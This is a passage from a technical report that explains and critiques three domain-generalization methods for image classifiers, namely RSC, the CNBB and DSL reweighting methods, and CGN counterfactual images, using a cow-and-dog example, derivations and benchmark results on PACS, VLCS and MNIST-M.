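| One classifier is the best possible on every distribution | Yes if the object alone settles the label; otherwise the best use of the background depends on the mix |
| Incidental features cancel out on average over all the distributions of interest | Perhaps over all possible mixes, but a training set comes from only one |
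| Hiding the most predictive features raises the training loss | Usually, for background and object features alike |
| The learning rate is small enough to ignore its square | Approximately, and regardless of the background |

The cow-and-dog example from the beginning of the report violates the second assumption. The shape feature in that example is imperfect, so the best classifier for the training set and the best classifier for the reversed set use the grass in opposite ways.

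The third assumption is the more serious problem. In the supplement's example, distributions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with training data from the lower half and test data from the upper half. The training data then averages 0.25 rather than the overall 0.5, so the incidental part does not cancel out. The proof nevertheless treats the change from training to test as random variation around zero, which is why the right-hand side of the bound approaches zero as *n* grows, even if ξ(*p*) is large. But a classifier that goes only by grass and snow fails on the reversed mix no matter how many photographs with the same bias it has seen. The bound therefore offers little assurance about backgrounds, and the case for RSC depends on experiments.

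### Results on PACS and other datasets

PACS contains 9,991 images of dogs, elephants, giraffes, guitars, horses, houses and people in four domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers train a network on three domains, test it on the fourth, and repeat until they have tested on each domain. Huang and colleagues trained for 30 passes through the data and averaged five runs. They took the baseline figures from earlier papers instead of retraining those networks.

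The RSC paper also reports results on three other datasets. VLCS has five classes of photographs from four existing collections, and Office-Home has 65 kinds of everyday object in four image styles. For ImageNet-Sketch, a network trains on ImageNet photographs and then classifies sketches of the same 1,000 classes.

| Dataset | Network | Ordinary training | RSC | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
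| PACS | AlexNet | 71.52% | 76.05% | 4.5 |
| PACS | ResNet-18 | 79.94% | 85.15% | 5.2 |
| PACS | ResNet-50 | 83.29% | 87.83% | 4.5 |
| VLCS | AlexNet | 72.76% | 75.43% | 2.7 |
| Office-Home | ResNet-18 | 60.51% | 63.12% | 2.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | AlexNet | 12.04% | 16.12% | 4.1 |

RSC also had a higher average accuracy than every other method in these comparisons. On PACS with a ResNet-18, the best of the others averaged 81.70%.

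Most of the gain on PACS comes from the drawings. With the ResNet-18, accuracy rose by 10.3 points on sketches, 6.4 on cartoons and 4.5 on paintings, but fell by 0.3 on photographs, where ordinary training already reached 96.28%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the sketches, which have no colour, require the network to recognise the object itself. A network that has learned to work without the colours and textures it relies on most would have an advantage there. Recognising a sketch is a different test from recognising a cow in an unfamiliar place. VLCS is closer to the second test because all its images are photographs, but its collections differ in much more than their backgrounds. None of these experiments isolates the background or uses NICO.

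Huang and colleagues also varied the settings of RSC on PACS. With the spatial version applied to half the images, accuracy was highest, at 83.95%, when RSC hid a third of the cells. It fell to 81.97% when RSC hid two thirds of them and to 82.84% when it hid 13.7% of them. This is expected if hiding too little has hardly any effect and hiding too much leaves the network nothing to learn from. Varying the share of images from a quarter to a half mattered less, with accuracy staying between 83.78% and 84.17%. Adding the channel-wise version raised accuracy from 84.17% to 85.15%. Applying RSC to an earlier layer gave 81.33%, and applying it to both layers gave 83.19%, so hiding the features closest to the final answer seems to work best.

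These comparisons used accuracy on the held-out domains, which are also the test sets in the main results. The spatial version scored 82.91% at the initial settings, with half the cells hidden in half the images. The remaining 2.2 points of the gain came from choices Huang and colleagues made using PACS test results, so the 85.15% is probably somewhat optimistic. Reruns of their code in the 2021 thesis and by Michalkiewicz and colleagues averaged 83.1% and 83.9%. The gains on VLCS and Office-Home are less affected by this problem, because Huang and colleagues kept the settings they had chosen on PACS.

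RSC helped slightly even without a shift. On the standard ImageNet test, it raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76.13% to 77.18%, and that of the much larger ResNet-152 from 78.31% to 78.89%. The baseline figures come from publicly released networks, and the RSC networks had 80 more passes of training. If the baselines did not have the same extra training, that training could explain part of the difference.

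### Influence and spuriousness

The main objection to RSC is that a gradient measures how much a feature influences the score, not whether the feature will still predict the label in other settings. Grass and a cow's outline can have the same gradient, and RSC cannot use the training loss to distinguish them either.

Huang and colleagues argue that several signals in the training images can predict the label, and that a network can achieve a low loss using only one of them. In a picture book, for instance, a chubby face may be enough to recognise a cat. If the signal a network relies on most is hidden during training, the network will learn others, and some of these may still work on new images when the first fails. Huang and colleagues do not claim that RSC identifies spurious features. It helps with backgrounds only if the remaining signals include the object. A field also has a horizon,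 fences and a characteristic light, so a network that can no longer use the grass may learn another part of the scenery instead.

Other methods look for spurious features by comparing groups of training images. *DomainDrop* (Guo, 2023) measures how much each channel's activity varies between training domains and mutes the most variable channels. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) introduces the AND-mask, which updates a weight only if the gradients from different training environments largely agree on the direction. In a synthetic test where each environment had its own easy shortcut and all of them shared a harder pattern, a strict AND-mask removed most of the shortcuts' influence. RSC cannot make such comparisons because it works with one pooled set of images, but it can be used where nobody has sorted the images into domains. The comparisons also fail if every group contains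 the same bias, for example if cows stand on grass in all of them.

Even a perfect ranking of features would help only if each feature responded mainly to the object or mainly to the background. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) tested this by ranking the features of pretrained networks by how much they respond to the background. With a ResNet-50, a classifier that used only the 50 features that responded least to the background had clearly higher worst-group accuracy than one that used all the features. The same procedure lowered accuracy with DINOv2, probably because its individual features mix object and background, so hiding one removes information about both.

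## How do CNBB and DSL reweight the training images?

CNBB and DSL change how much each photograph counts during training, so that a rare photograph of a cow on snow influences the network more than one of the many photographs of cows on grass. Unlike RSC, which changes which features the network can use, they leave all the features available. CNBB and DSL both come from Peng Cui's research group at Tsinghua University.

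### Weights and the effective sample size

The cow-and-dog training set has 90 cows on grass, 90 dogs on snow, 10 cows on snow and 10 dogs on grass. If animal and background were independent, each combination would have 50 photographs. The weight for animal *y* on background *c* is the share that the combination would have under independence, divided by its actual share:

$$w(y,c)=\frac{P(y)\,P(c)}{P(y,c)}$$

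A photograph of a common combination gets a weight of 0.25/0.45 = 5/9, and one of a rare combination gets 0.25/0.05 = 5. Training multiplies each image's loss by its weight. Each combination now has a total weight of 50, so the grass no longer helps to predict the animal. The rule based only on the background is right for half of the weighted set. A shape feature that is right 80% of the time on either background keeps that accuracy, so using the shape alone now gives the lowest loss.

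The disadvantage is that 20 photographs carry half of the total weight. If one of the ten cows on snow happens to be blurred or unusually dark, that accident counts nine times as much as the same accident in a picture of a cow on grass. Statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted images that would give an average of the same precision:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{200^2}{180\times(5/9)^2+20\times 5^2}=\frac{40{,}000}{555.6}=72$$

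The weighted set of 200 images is therefore worth only 72. The loss grows quickly as the correlation gets stronger:

| Share of each animal on its usual background | Weight of a common image | Weight of a rare image | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.83 | 1.25 | 192 |
| 80% | 0.63 | 2.5 | 128 |
| 90% | 0.56 | 5 | 72 |
| 99% | 0.51 | 50 | 8 |

Reweighting can only change the influence of photographs already in the training set. At 100% correlation, no suitable weights exist, because the set has no photographs of cows on snow to give more weight to.

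### Balancing features without background labels

Calculating the weights above requires knowing the background of every photograph. CNBB and DSL use only the images and their class labels, so they balance the features that the network computes. If one feature responded only to the animal and another only to the grass, making them independent would produce the same weights of 5/9 and 5. Neither method can identify which features respond to the animal, so both try to make every feature independent of every other.

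Earlier methods from the same line of research reweighted the rows of numerical tables, as *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explains. DWR looks for weights that bring the covariance of every pair of columns to zero. SRDO shuffles each column separately, which removes all links between the columns. It then trains a classifier to tell real rows from shuffled ones and turns the classifier's output into weights. A real row gets a high weight if it is typical of the shuffled table but rare in the real one.

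Reweighting is harder with images because a network has hundreds of features, which keep changing while it learns, and because it processes the images in small batches rather than all at once. CNBB and DSL handle these difficulties differently.

### How CNBB balances a batch

CNBB adapts confounder balancing, a technique for estimating the effect of a treatment without a controlled experiment. Suppose the patients who took a drug are older on average than those who did not. A difference in health between the two groups could come from the drug or from age. Giving more weight to the younger patients who took the drug and the older ones who did not can make the average ages equal, which removes age as an explanation.

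He and colleagues apply this to each feature of the network in turn. Feature *j* plays the part of the drug and divides the batch into images in which it is active and images in which it is not. The weights should then give both groups the same average for every other feature. Write $I_{ij}=1$ if feature *j* is active in image *i* and 0 otherwise, and $g_{-j}(x_i)$ for all the features of the image except *j*. The balancing loss adds up the remaining differences over all *p* features:

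$$\min_{W}\ \sum_{j=1}^{p}\left\lVert\frac{\sum_i W_i I_{ij}\,g_{-j}(x_i)}{\sum_i W_i I_{ij}}-\frac{\sum_i W_i(1-I_{ij})\,g_{-j}(x_i)}{\sum_i W_i(1-I_{ij})}\right\rVert_2^2+\alpha\lVert W\rVert_2^2$$

The weights $W_i$ cannot be negative and must add up to 1.

Suppose a network has only two features. The first is +1 for a cow's shape and −1 for a dog's, and we assume for now that it always matches the animal. The second is +1 for grass and −1 for snow. With equal weights, the second feature averages (90 − 10)/100 = 0.8 among the cows and −0.8 among the dogs, a difference of 1.6, whose square is 2.56. Swapping the roles of the two features gives another 2.56, so the sum is 5.12. With the weights of 5/9 and 5, scaled to add up to 1, these averages and the sum are all zero.

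The last term of the loss, $\alpha\lVert W\rVert_2^2$, limits the loss of effective sample size. For weights that add up to 1, $\lVert W\rVert_2^2$ is exactly $1/n_{\mathrm{eff}}$, so the setting α determines how much imbalance CNBB accepts in order to use more of the data. Solving the two-feature example for several values of α gives:

| α | Share of grass images that show a cow, by weight | Effective sample size |
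|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 72 |
| 100 | 56% | 87 |
| 1,000 | 75% | 162 |
| 10,000 | 88% | 199 |

The network used by He and colleagues has 50 features, which gives 2,450 differences to balance instead of two, so these values of α do not carry over. They tried nine values between 1,000 and 500,000. In the experiment where they show the effect of α, the advantage over the ordinary network eventually vanished as α grew, as expected, because the weights become equal. They do not describe separate validation images for choosing among the nine values, so the choice may partly reflect the test set.

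Splitting a batch into two groups by a feature's value makes sense only if the feature is clearly active or clearly inactive. Values of 0.01 and −0.01 are almost the same, but a split at zero would put them in opposite groups. CNBB therefore passes the 50 features through tanh, which limits them to between −1 and 1, and adds a quantisation loss, $-\sum_i\lVert g(x_i)\rVert_2^2$. A value of 0.5 contributes −0.25 to this loss and 0.99 contributes −0.98, so training pushes the features towards −1 or 1.

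Near-binary features also make the balancing more thorough. If a feature takes only the values −1 and 1, its average determines how often each value occurs, so equal averages in the two groups mean that the two features are independent. For a feature with many possible values, equal averages would not guarantee independence. However, the restriction suits the small network in the original experiments better than standard networks. Zhang and colleagues, who developed DSL, could not get CNBB to work with a ResNet.

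CNBB trains the weights and the network in turn:

1. The network computes the 50 features for a batch of images, and CNBB records which features are active.
2. With the network held fixed, CNBB starts a new set of weights and adjusts them repeatedly to reduce the balancing loss. This step does not use the class labels.
3. With the weights held fixed, CNBB updates the network to reduce the weighted classification loss plus λ times the quantisation loss, where λ is another setting.
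4. It discards the weights and moves on to the next batch.

Computing weights within a batch avoids storing one for every training image, but a small batch may lack the uncommon combinations of animal and background needed to balance it. If 5% of a large training set are cows on snow and another 5% are dogs on grass, a random batch of 32 images has a 35% chance of lacking at least one of these combinations. Without any cows on snow, reweighting can make animal and background independent only by giving zero weight to all the cow images or all the snow images, so the batch stays unbalanced.

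### Zero correlation and random Fourier features

Zhang and colleagues call their method StableNet and do not use the abbreviation DSL. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) also call it StableNet in *Improving Multi-Interest Network with Stable Learning*. In computing, "DSL" more often means a domain-specific language or a digital subscriber line.

DSL keeps the features continuous and measures the dependence between them more thoroughly. Covariance, the usual measure of a link between two quantities, detects only linear relationships. In the cow-and-dog set, for example, let *S* be +1 for a cow's shape and −1 for a dog's, let *B* be +1 for grass and −1 for snow, and suppose the network has learned the features *T* = (*S* + *B*)/2 and *D* = (*S* − *B*)/2.

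| Photographs | Number | *T* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 90 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog on snow | 90 | −1 | 0 |
| Cow on snow | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog on grass | 10 | 0 | −1 |

Both features average zero, and so does their product, so their covariance is zero. But they are far from independent, because whenever one is nonzero, the other is zero. A method that removes only linear correlation would leave this dependence in place.

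Two quantities are independent if no function of the first has any covariance with any function of the second. Nobody can check all functions, so DSL checks a random sample of cosine waves, known as random Fourier features:

$$u(x)=\sqrt{2}\,\cos(\omega x+\varphi),\qquad \omega\sim N(0,1),\quad \varphi\sim\mathrm{Uniform}(0,2\pi)$$

With ω = 1 and φ = 0, this function turns both 1 and −1 into 0.76, and 0 into 1.41. The transformed *T* is therefore low exactly when the transformed *D* is high, and their covariance is −0.04 instead of zero. A single wave can miss a relationship, so DSL draws several for each feature. Zhang and colleagues use five, which earlier work on independence tests had found to be enough. Each pair of features then has 25 covariances. The 512 features of a ResNet-18 form 130,816 pairs, so there are about 3.3 million covariances in total.

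An established alternative, the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), covers all such functions at once by comparing every pair of images. Zhang and colleagues rejected it because it requires more computation as the batch grows. Liu and colleagues used HSIC in a recommender system, weighting the training examples to make the representations of a user's different interests independent.

### The weighted loss of DSL

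For two features *A* and *B*, write **u** and **v** for their lists of random cosine waves. Zhang and colleagues define the weighted cross-covariance over *n* images as:

$$\hat\Sigma_{AB;w}=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(w_i\mathbf{u}(A_i)-\frac1n\sum_{j}w_j\mathbf{u}(A_j)\Big)^{\!\top}\Big(w_i\mathbf{v}(B_i)-\frac1n\sum_{j}w_j\mathbf{v}(B_j)\Big)$$

DSL squares all the entries of this matrix, adds them up over all pairs of features $Z_a$ and $Z_b$, and looks for the weights that make the total smallest:

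$$w^{*}=\arg\min_{w}\sum_{a<b}\big\lVert\hat\Sigma_{Z_aZ_b;w}\big\rVert_F^2\qquad\text{with } w_i\ge 0,\ \ \sum_i w_i=n$$

The printed definition of the covariance multiplies both factors by $w_i$, so the weight enters each product twice, whereas the usual weighted covariance, which DWR uses, includes it once. In the cow-and-dog example, for features *S* and *B* without the cosine waves, the usual covariance is zero at the weights of 5/9 and 5. The printed one is zero at 5/6 and 5/2, and cows would still make up 75% of the grass pictures by weight. This may be an error in the notation rather than in the experiments, but anyone who programs DSL from the paper has to choose between the two versions.

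### How DSL trains across batches

DSL keeps a summary of earlier batches because learning one weight for every training image would otherwise require the features of the entire dataset at each step. It saves *k* groups of features and weights, each the size of one batch, and appends them to the current batch when it computes the dependence. Only the current batch's weights change during this step. Storage therefore depends on *k* and the batch size rather than on the number of training images.

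After each batch, DSL blends the new features $Z_L$ into every saved group:

$$Z'_{G}=\alpha Z_{G}+(1-\alpha)Z_{L}$$

The saved weights change in the same way. This α is unrelated to the one in CNBB. With α = 0.9, a batch makes up 10% of the saved group at first and about 3.5% ten batches later. Each group has its own α, so some groups change quickly and others keep a longer history.

One training step of DSL runs as follows:

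1. The network computes the features of the current batch.
2. DSL loads the saved features and weights and adds them to those of the batch.
3. It adjusts the weights of the current images several times to reduce the dependence between features, while the network stays fixed. A penalty keeps the weights from becoming too extreme.
4. It multiplies the classification loss of each image by its weight and updates the whole network.
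5. It blends the new features and weights into the saved groups.

At test time, DSL needs no weights, and the network classifies images in the ordinary way.

The blending makes the saved groups less like real data. The first row of a saved group mixes the features of the first image in each successive batch, and these images are unrelated. Linear correlations survive this mixing, but non-linear ones largely disappear. If each saved row averages many images, *T* and *D* from the example become almost independent in the saved group, although they are strongly dependent in the real photographs. The saved groups should therefore help mostly with linear dependence, while detecting non-linear dependence should rely more on the current batch and the groups with a short memory.

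Zhang and colleagues tested both additions on NICO. Without the cosine waves, DSL removed only linear correlation and was less accurate. Without saved features, its accuracy varied noticeably between runs. Saving more features reduced this variation considerably and raised average accuracy slightly.

### Results on PACS and VLCS

Zhang and colleagues tested DSL on PACS and VLCS, using a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. They trained for 30 passes through the data and averaged the results of three runs. They used the classic setting, an unbalanced setting with a ratio of 5:1:1 between the three training domains, and an unbalanced and flexible setting in which each class had its own dominant domain and test domain.

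| Dataset and setting | Ordinary training | RSC | DSL | Gain of DSL over ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, classic | 79.90% | 85.15% | 84.69% | 4.8 |
| PACS, unbalanced | 72.93% | 76.06% | 79.66% | 6.7 |
| PACS, unbalanced and flexible | 39.02% | 39.49% | 45.14% | 6.1 |
| VLCS, classic | 72.48% | 76.16% | 77.65% | 5.2 |
| VLCS, unbalanced | 61.54% | 64.33% | 67.99% | 6.4 |
| VLCS, unbalanced and flexible | 73.77% | 74.81% | 79.15% | 5.4 |

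The flexible test on PACS is the closest to the cow-and-dog problem. For example, the training set has 350 cartoons, 70 paintings and 70 photographs of dogs, but all the dogs in the test set are sketches. The training sketches are of elephants, guitars, horses and houses, so the network can learn to treat a sketch as evidence against "dog". Accuracy after reweighting is 45%, so much of this problem remains.

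The paper's tables give no error margins, and the results at other ratios suggest that chance affects accuracy considerably. On PACS, changing the ratio from 3:1:1 to 2:1:1 lowered accuracy from 78.07% to 75.52% for ordinary training and from 82.44% to 80.42% for DSL, although the training data were more balanced and more numerous, which should have raised it. A difference of two or three points is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another. DSL's gains over ordinary training are larger and occur on both datasets, but its lead over RSC is sometimes only one or two points.

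Uneven weights alone do not seem to explain the gains. Zhang and colleagues also tried focal loss, which gives more weight to images that the network classifies poorly. At a ratio of 3:1:1, focal loss lowered accuracy from 78.07% to 76.09% on PACS and from 65.24% to 59.92% on VLCS, while DSL raised accuracy on both datasets by more than three points.

### Results with controlled backgrounds on MNIST-M

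MNIST-M consists of handwritten digits on patches cut from photographs, so it allows much better control over the background. Zhang and colleagues used 200 photographs. In training, each digit appeared mostly on patches from one photograph. In the test, those patches appeared behind a different digit, so a network that relied on the background would give the wrong answer. The network had four convolutional layers and no pretraining.

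| Share of each digit's training images on its main background | Ordinary training | RSC | DSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random backgrounds | 96.93% | 96.94% | 97.35% |
| 50% | 93.76% | 93.43% | 95.33% |
| 70% | 88.13% | 85.78% | 91.24% |
| 80% | 81.48% | 81.68% | 87.04% |
| 90% | 68.43% | 69.15% | 75.69% |
| 95% | 66.11% | 65.12% | 75.46% |

The gain from DSL grows from 0.4 points with random backgrounds to 9.4 points at 95%. This is what one would expect if the weights reduce the influence of the background, and it is the best evidence for the method among these experiments. DSL still loses 22 points between the first row and the last, compared with 31 for ordinary training, so it prevents less than a third of the loss.

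RSC does no better than ordinary training here. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it treats the few images on other backgrounds as outliers, which strengthens the link between digit and background. The comparison may also disadvantage RSC, because they ran it with the settings that Huang and colleagues chose on PACS in the RSC paper.

However, digits are a much simpler problem than animals. Unlike a cow in a photograph, a digit has a plain shape that almost always identifies it, and pasting it onto a patch makes it otherwise independent of the background.

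### When independent features lead to a stable classifier

Both methods assume that a classifier trained on independent features will rely on the object. Xu and colleagues examine the conditions under which this is true. They call a set of features stable if knowing the remaining features as well would not change the expected label:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S]=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]$$

Here *X* stands for all the features and *S* for some of them. The smallest such *S* contains everything a classifier needs, and Xu and colleagues prove that reweighting can find it. Their result applies to a linear model fitted by weighted least squares, even when the true relationship between features and label is nonlinear.

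The core of the proof is short. Suppose that the weights depend only on the features, that they make all features independent, and that each feature has a weighted average of zero. Because the features are then uncorrelated, the coefficient of feature $X_i$ depends only on its own link with the label:

$$\beta_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_w[X_iY]}{\mathbb{E}_w[X_i^2]}$$

If $X_i$ is not in the stable set, the expected label depends only on *S*, and $X_i$ is independent of *S*. Hence:

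$$\mathbb{E}_w[X_iY]=\mathbb{E}_w\big[X_i\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S]\big]=\mathbb{E}_w[X_i]\;\mathbb{E}_w\big[\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S]\big]=0$$

A background feature outside the stable set therefore gets a coefficient of zero. The guarantee is weaker for features in the stable set, since each gets a nonzero coefficient under some balancing weights but not necessarily under all of them.

The theorem requires unlimited data, perfect weights and a training set in which every combination of feature values can occur. It also requires covariate shift, meaning that the mix of features may change between training and test but the probability of each label given the features stays the same. Xu and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error when the data are finite and the weights are imperfect. One part of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of images, but increases with the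 largest weight. Another part depends on the error in the weights, so more images do not reduce it unless the weights also improve.

Synthetic data support the theorem under conditions close to these. Xu and colleagues generated 10,000 examples with ten variables, five of which determined the outcome, and made two of the others misleading. DWR and SRDO identified the five useful variables better than standard feature selection methods, although DWR failed when the correlation was strong and the outcome depended on the variables in a complicated way. Each variable in these data was either useful or useless from the start, whereas a single feature of a network may combine useful and useless information.

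### An imperfect shape feature

The theorem does not apply to the original cow-and-dog example, in which the shape is right only 80% of the time. The background then provides information that the shape does not, so the background belongs to the stable set. The covariate shift assumption also fails, because a picture with a cow-like shape and a grass background has a 97% probability of showing a cow in the training set and a 31% probability in the reversed set.

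The shape feature and the background indicate the same animal in 74% of the training images. Making them independent would require a weight of 0.50/0.74 = 0.68 for these images and 0.50/0.26 = 1.92 for the others. Cows would then make up 83% of the grass images by weight, down from 90%. The accuracy of the shape feature would fall from 80% to 64%, because the upweighted images include most of those in which the shape feature is wrong.

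These weights do not change the best classifier. They depend only on the features, so the probability of a cow given each combination of shape and background stays the same. The background still has log-odds of 2.20 and the shape 1.39, so the network still classifies a cow on snow as a dog. The weights of 5/9 and 5 worked because they balanced the background against the true animal, whereas these balance it against the shape, which is an unreliable sign of the animal.

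Reweighting can change the result when the model is too simple to represent the true relationship. A linear model of a curved relationship makes systematic errors, and a background feature that happens to correlate with those errors can reduce them. It can no longer do so once reweighting makes the features independent. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction*, built a mismatch between the model and the true relationship into their synthetic data, because otherwise even an ordinary model would find the right variables. Deep networks are much more flexible than linear models, but they learn from limited data in a limited number of steps, so weights may still affect which features they learn first. The theorem does not cover that learning process, and the results on MNIST-M are better evidence for this effect than the mathematics.

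### Features that mix animal and background

A network can also represent the same information in features that combine animal and background, such as *T* and *D* above. A final layer can recover the shape by adding them and the background by subtracting one from the other, so the classification loss does little to favor separate features. But no useful weights can make *T* and *D* independent, because at least one of them is zero in every image, which violates the condition that every combination of values must occur.

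DSL would even choose harmful weights here. If the common combinations have a total share *q* of the weight, the dependence between *T* and *D* is proportional to *q*(1 − *q*). It is greatest at *q* = 0.5, where animal and background are independent. Starting from *q* = 0.9, DSL could reduce the dependence only by giving more weight to the cows on grass and dogs on snow. Real networks have hundreds of features and will rarely be this extreme, but the example shows that independent features help only if they already separate the animal from its surroundings to some extent.

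Zhang and colleagues use saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect the score, as evidence that DSL leads the network to focus on the object. In their examples, the ordinary network responds to both the dog and the water around it, while the network trained with DSL responds mostly to the dog. The paper does not report how often this happens over a whole test set, and selected examples cannot show it.

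### The cost of balancing every feature

Many features of an object belong together, as a cow's muzzle does with its legs and coat. Removing the correlations between them does not remove their correlation with the background. *Out-of-distribution Generalization via Partial Feature Decorrelation* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2020) criticises earlier reweighting methods for ignoring such connections. If two features of the cow agree in 90% of the images, reweighting to make them independent reduces 200 images to an effective 72, just as it did for animal and background. Doing this for two separate pairs of features would leave an effective 26 images, and for three pairs, 9.

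The features also have too many links between them for the weights to remove. Yu and colleagues show that bringing all the covariances and averages of *p* features to zero has many solutions, if it has any, once the number of images exceeds *p*(*p* + 1)/2 + 1. For the 512 features of a ResNet-18, that threshold is 131,329 images. PACS has 9,991 and NICO nearly 25,000, so there are far more conditions to meet than weights to adjust, even before the cosine waves multiply the conditions by 25. For the 50 features of CNBB, the threshold is 1,276 images, still far more than a typical batch contains. Both methods can therefore reduce the dependence between features but usually cannot eliminate it.

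Yu and colleagues measured this drawback on synthetic data in which the useful variables were strongly correlated. They trained each method in one environment and tested it in several others, some with the misleading correlation reversed. The table gives the average prediction error and its standard deviation across test environments.

| Method | Average error, 1,000 examples | Standard deviation | Average error, 15,000 examples | Standard deviation |
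|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.393 | 0.057 | 0.382 | 0.045 |
| DWR | 0.600 | 0.054 | 0.391 | 0.038 |
| DWR with averaged weights | 0.507 | 0.039 | 0.375 | 0.026 |
| SRDO | 0.405 | 0.034 | 0.428 | 0.030 |
| SRDO with averaged weights | 0.392 | 0.036 | 0.418 | 0.030 |

With 1,000 examples, DWR's average error is about 50% higher than that of ordinary least squares. Its error varies slightly less between environments, so it gains some stability but is less accurate overall. With more data, this disadvantage nearly disappears. The trade-off also depends on the kind of data. In another test, where both the useful and the misleading variables had moderately strong correlations among themselves, SRDO reduced the average error from 0.532 to 0.460 and the standard deviation from 0.158 to 0.072 with only 1,000 examples.

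As a remedy, Yu and colleagues learn ten sets of weights from different random starting points and average them. The sets give extreme weights to different examples, so averaging evens these out. This reduced nearly all of the average errors in their comparisons, including those for real tabular data on house prices and incomes. They did not test it with DSL or CNBB.

Guo and colleagues change the features instead of reweighting the images. A second network learns to predict each feature from the others, which separates the predictable part of the feature from the rest. While the classifier trains, a penalty reduces the correlation between this predictable part and the other features. The second network's size doesn't depend on the number of images, whereas earlier reweighting methods needed one weight per image. CNBB and DSL had already avoided most of that storage by working with batches.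 The penalty also doesn't distinguish object features from background features, so it can weaken the link between a cow's muzzle and its legs as well as the link between the cow and the grass.

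## How does CGN make counterfactual training images?

In *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, Sauer and Geiger (2021) built an image generator that takes one class for an object's shape, another for its texture and a third for its background. CGN can generate pictures of cows on other backgrounds even when every cow in the training set stands on grass, a case where reweighting cannot help. Sauer and Geiger then trained a classifier on a mixture of these images and real photographs.

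### Three mechanisms and a fixed rule

Sauer and Geiger treat a photograph as the product of separate causal steps, or mechanisms. One mechanism determines the object's shape, one its texture and one the background, and a change to one leaves the others as they were. Each mechanism is a neural network that receives a class label *y* and a list of random numbers *u*, which determine, for example, which of many possible dogs it draws:

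$$m=f_{\text{shape}}(y_1,u_1)\qquad f=f_{\text{text}}(y_2,u_2)\qquad b=f_{\text{bg}}(y_3,u_3)$$

The mask *m* contains a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, with 1 inside the object and 0 outside it. The foreground *f* is a whole image filled with the object's texture, and *b* is a scene without the object. A fixed formula, the composer, joins them pixel by pixel:

$$x = m\odot f+(1-m)\odot b$$

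If all three mechanisms receive the label "dog", the result should be an ordinary picture of a dog. If they receive different labels, it could be a dog's shape with a cow's texture on a snowy background. The background input is also a class, so CGN has no label for snow, and a user would have to choose a class that people usually photograph in snow, such as "snowmobile". One of Sauer and Geiger's examples is a triumphal arch with an elephant's skin in front of the background for "viaduct". ImageNet's 1,000 classes allow a billion combinations.

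Suppose a CGN has learned the proportions of the cow-and-dog training set and draws the shape and background labels independently. Half of the cow shapes then get a cow background, which is grass 90% of the time, and half get a dog background, which is grass 10% of the time. As a result, 50% of the cow shapes and 50% of the dog shapes are on grass, so the background no longer helps to predict the shape. The share is also 50% if every real cow is on grass and every real dog is on snow.

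The images are counterfactual in a limited sense. As Komanduri, Wu and colleagues (2023) explain in *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation*, a counterfactual concerns a particular observation, such as how this photograph would look if the dog had been on snow. Answering that requires inferring the random factors behind the observation, changing the variable of interest, and computing the new outcome. CGN doesn't need to infer the random factors because it samples them itself. It can put a dog it generated on a new background, but it has no procedure for doing this to a real photograph.

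### How each mechanism learns its part

For ImageNet, all three mechanisms start as copies of BigGAN, a network that generates realistic 256-by-256-pixel images of a requested ImageNet class. BigGAN generates complete images, so training has to make each copy leave something out. A fourth, unchanged BigGAN supplies the target images, so this stage uses no real photographs. During training, all the networks receive the same label and the same random numbers. A reconstruction loss penalises differences between the composer's image and the target, both in their pixels and in the features that a standard classifier computes from them.

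With the reconstruction loss alone, the mask could become 1 everywhere. The texture network could then draw the whole picture, and the background network would have nothing to learn. Each mechanism therefore has its own loss.

**Shape.** The BigGAN copy passes its image to U2-Net, which outlines the most conspicuous object in a picture. U2-Net learned to do this from 10,553 images with outlines, so CGN depends on information beyond the class labels. U2-Net alone is not enough, because it may include part of a tree in the outline of an elephant. The BigGAN copy gradually learns to exaggerate the parts that belong to the class, which makes them easier to outline. One loss term pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1. Its cost for a pixel is 1 at a value of 0.5, but only 0.08 at 0.99. Another is meant to keep the object between 10% and 90% of the image:

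$$\mathcal L_{\text{mask}}=\max(0,\;0.1-\bar m)+\max(0,\;\bar m-0.9)$$

Here $\bar m$ is the average mask value. The paper's formula has 0.1 in place of 0.9, which would penalise every mask that does not cover exactly 10% of the image. This is probably a typo, since the text gives the range as 10% to 90%.

To learn texture, CGN cuts 36 patches of 15 by 15 pixels from where the mask is closest to 1, arranges them in a 6-by-6 grid and enlarges the grid to the size of the image. The texture loss compares the features of the foreground image with those of the grid. During training, fur or feathers spread across the whole foreground, and the animal's outline disappears. The patches are large enough to preserve details such as an eye.

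**Background.** The second BigGAN copy also sends its image through U2-Net, but here the loss penalises anything that U2-Net detects as an object. During training, the object shrinks and then vanishes, and the network fills the gap with scenery. Sauer and Geiger attribute this to the fact that BigGAN can already generate backgrounds and only has to unlearn drawing the object.

The total loss adds all these terms:

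$$\mathcal L=100\,\mathcal L_{\text{pixel}}+5\,\mathcal L_{\text{feature}}+300\,\mathcal L_{\text{binary}}+500\,\mathcal L_{\text{mask}}+5\,\mathcal L_{\text{text}}+2000\,\mathcal L_{\text{bg}}$$

The first two terms form the reconstruction loss, and the next two form the shape loss. The terms have different scales, so a larger multiplier does not mean that a term is more important.

Sauer and Geiger removed CGN's losses one at a time to find out whether it needs each one. Bagad, Hilders and colleagues (2022) repeated the test in *[Re] Reproducibility Study of "Counterfactual Generative Networks"*. The inception score in the table is a common measure of how realistic and varied generated images are. The unchanged BigGAN scored 202.9.

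| Loss removed | Inception score, original | Average mask, original | Inception score, replication | Average mask, replication |
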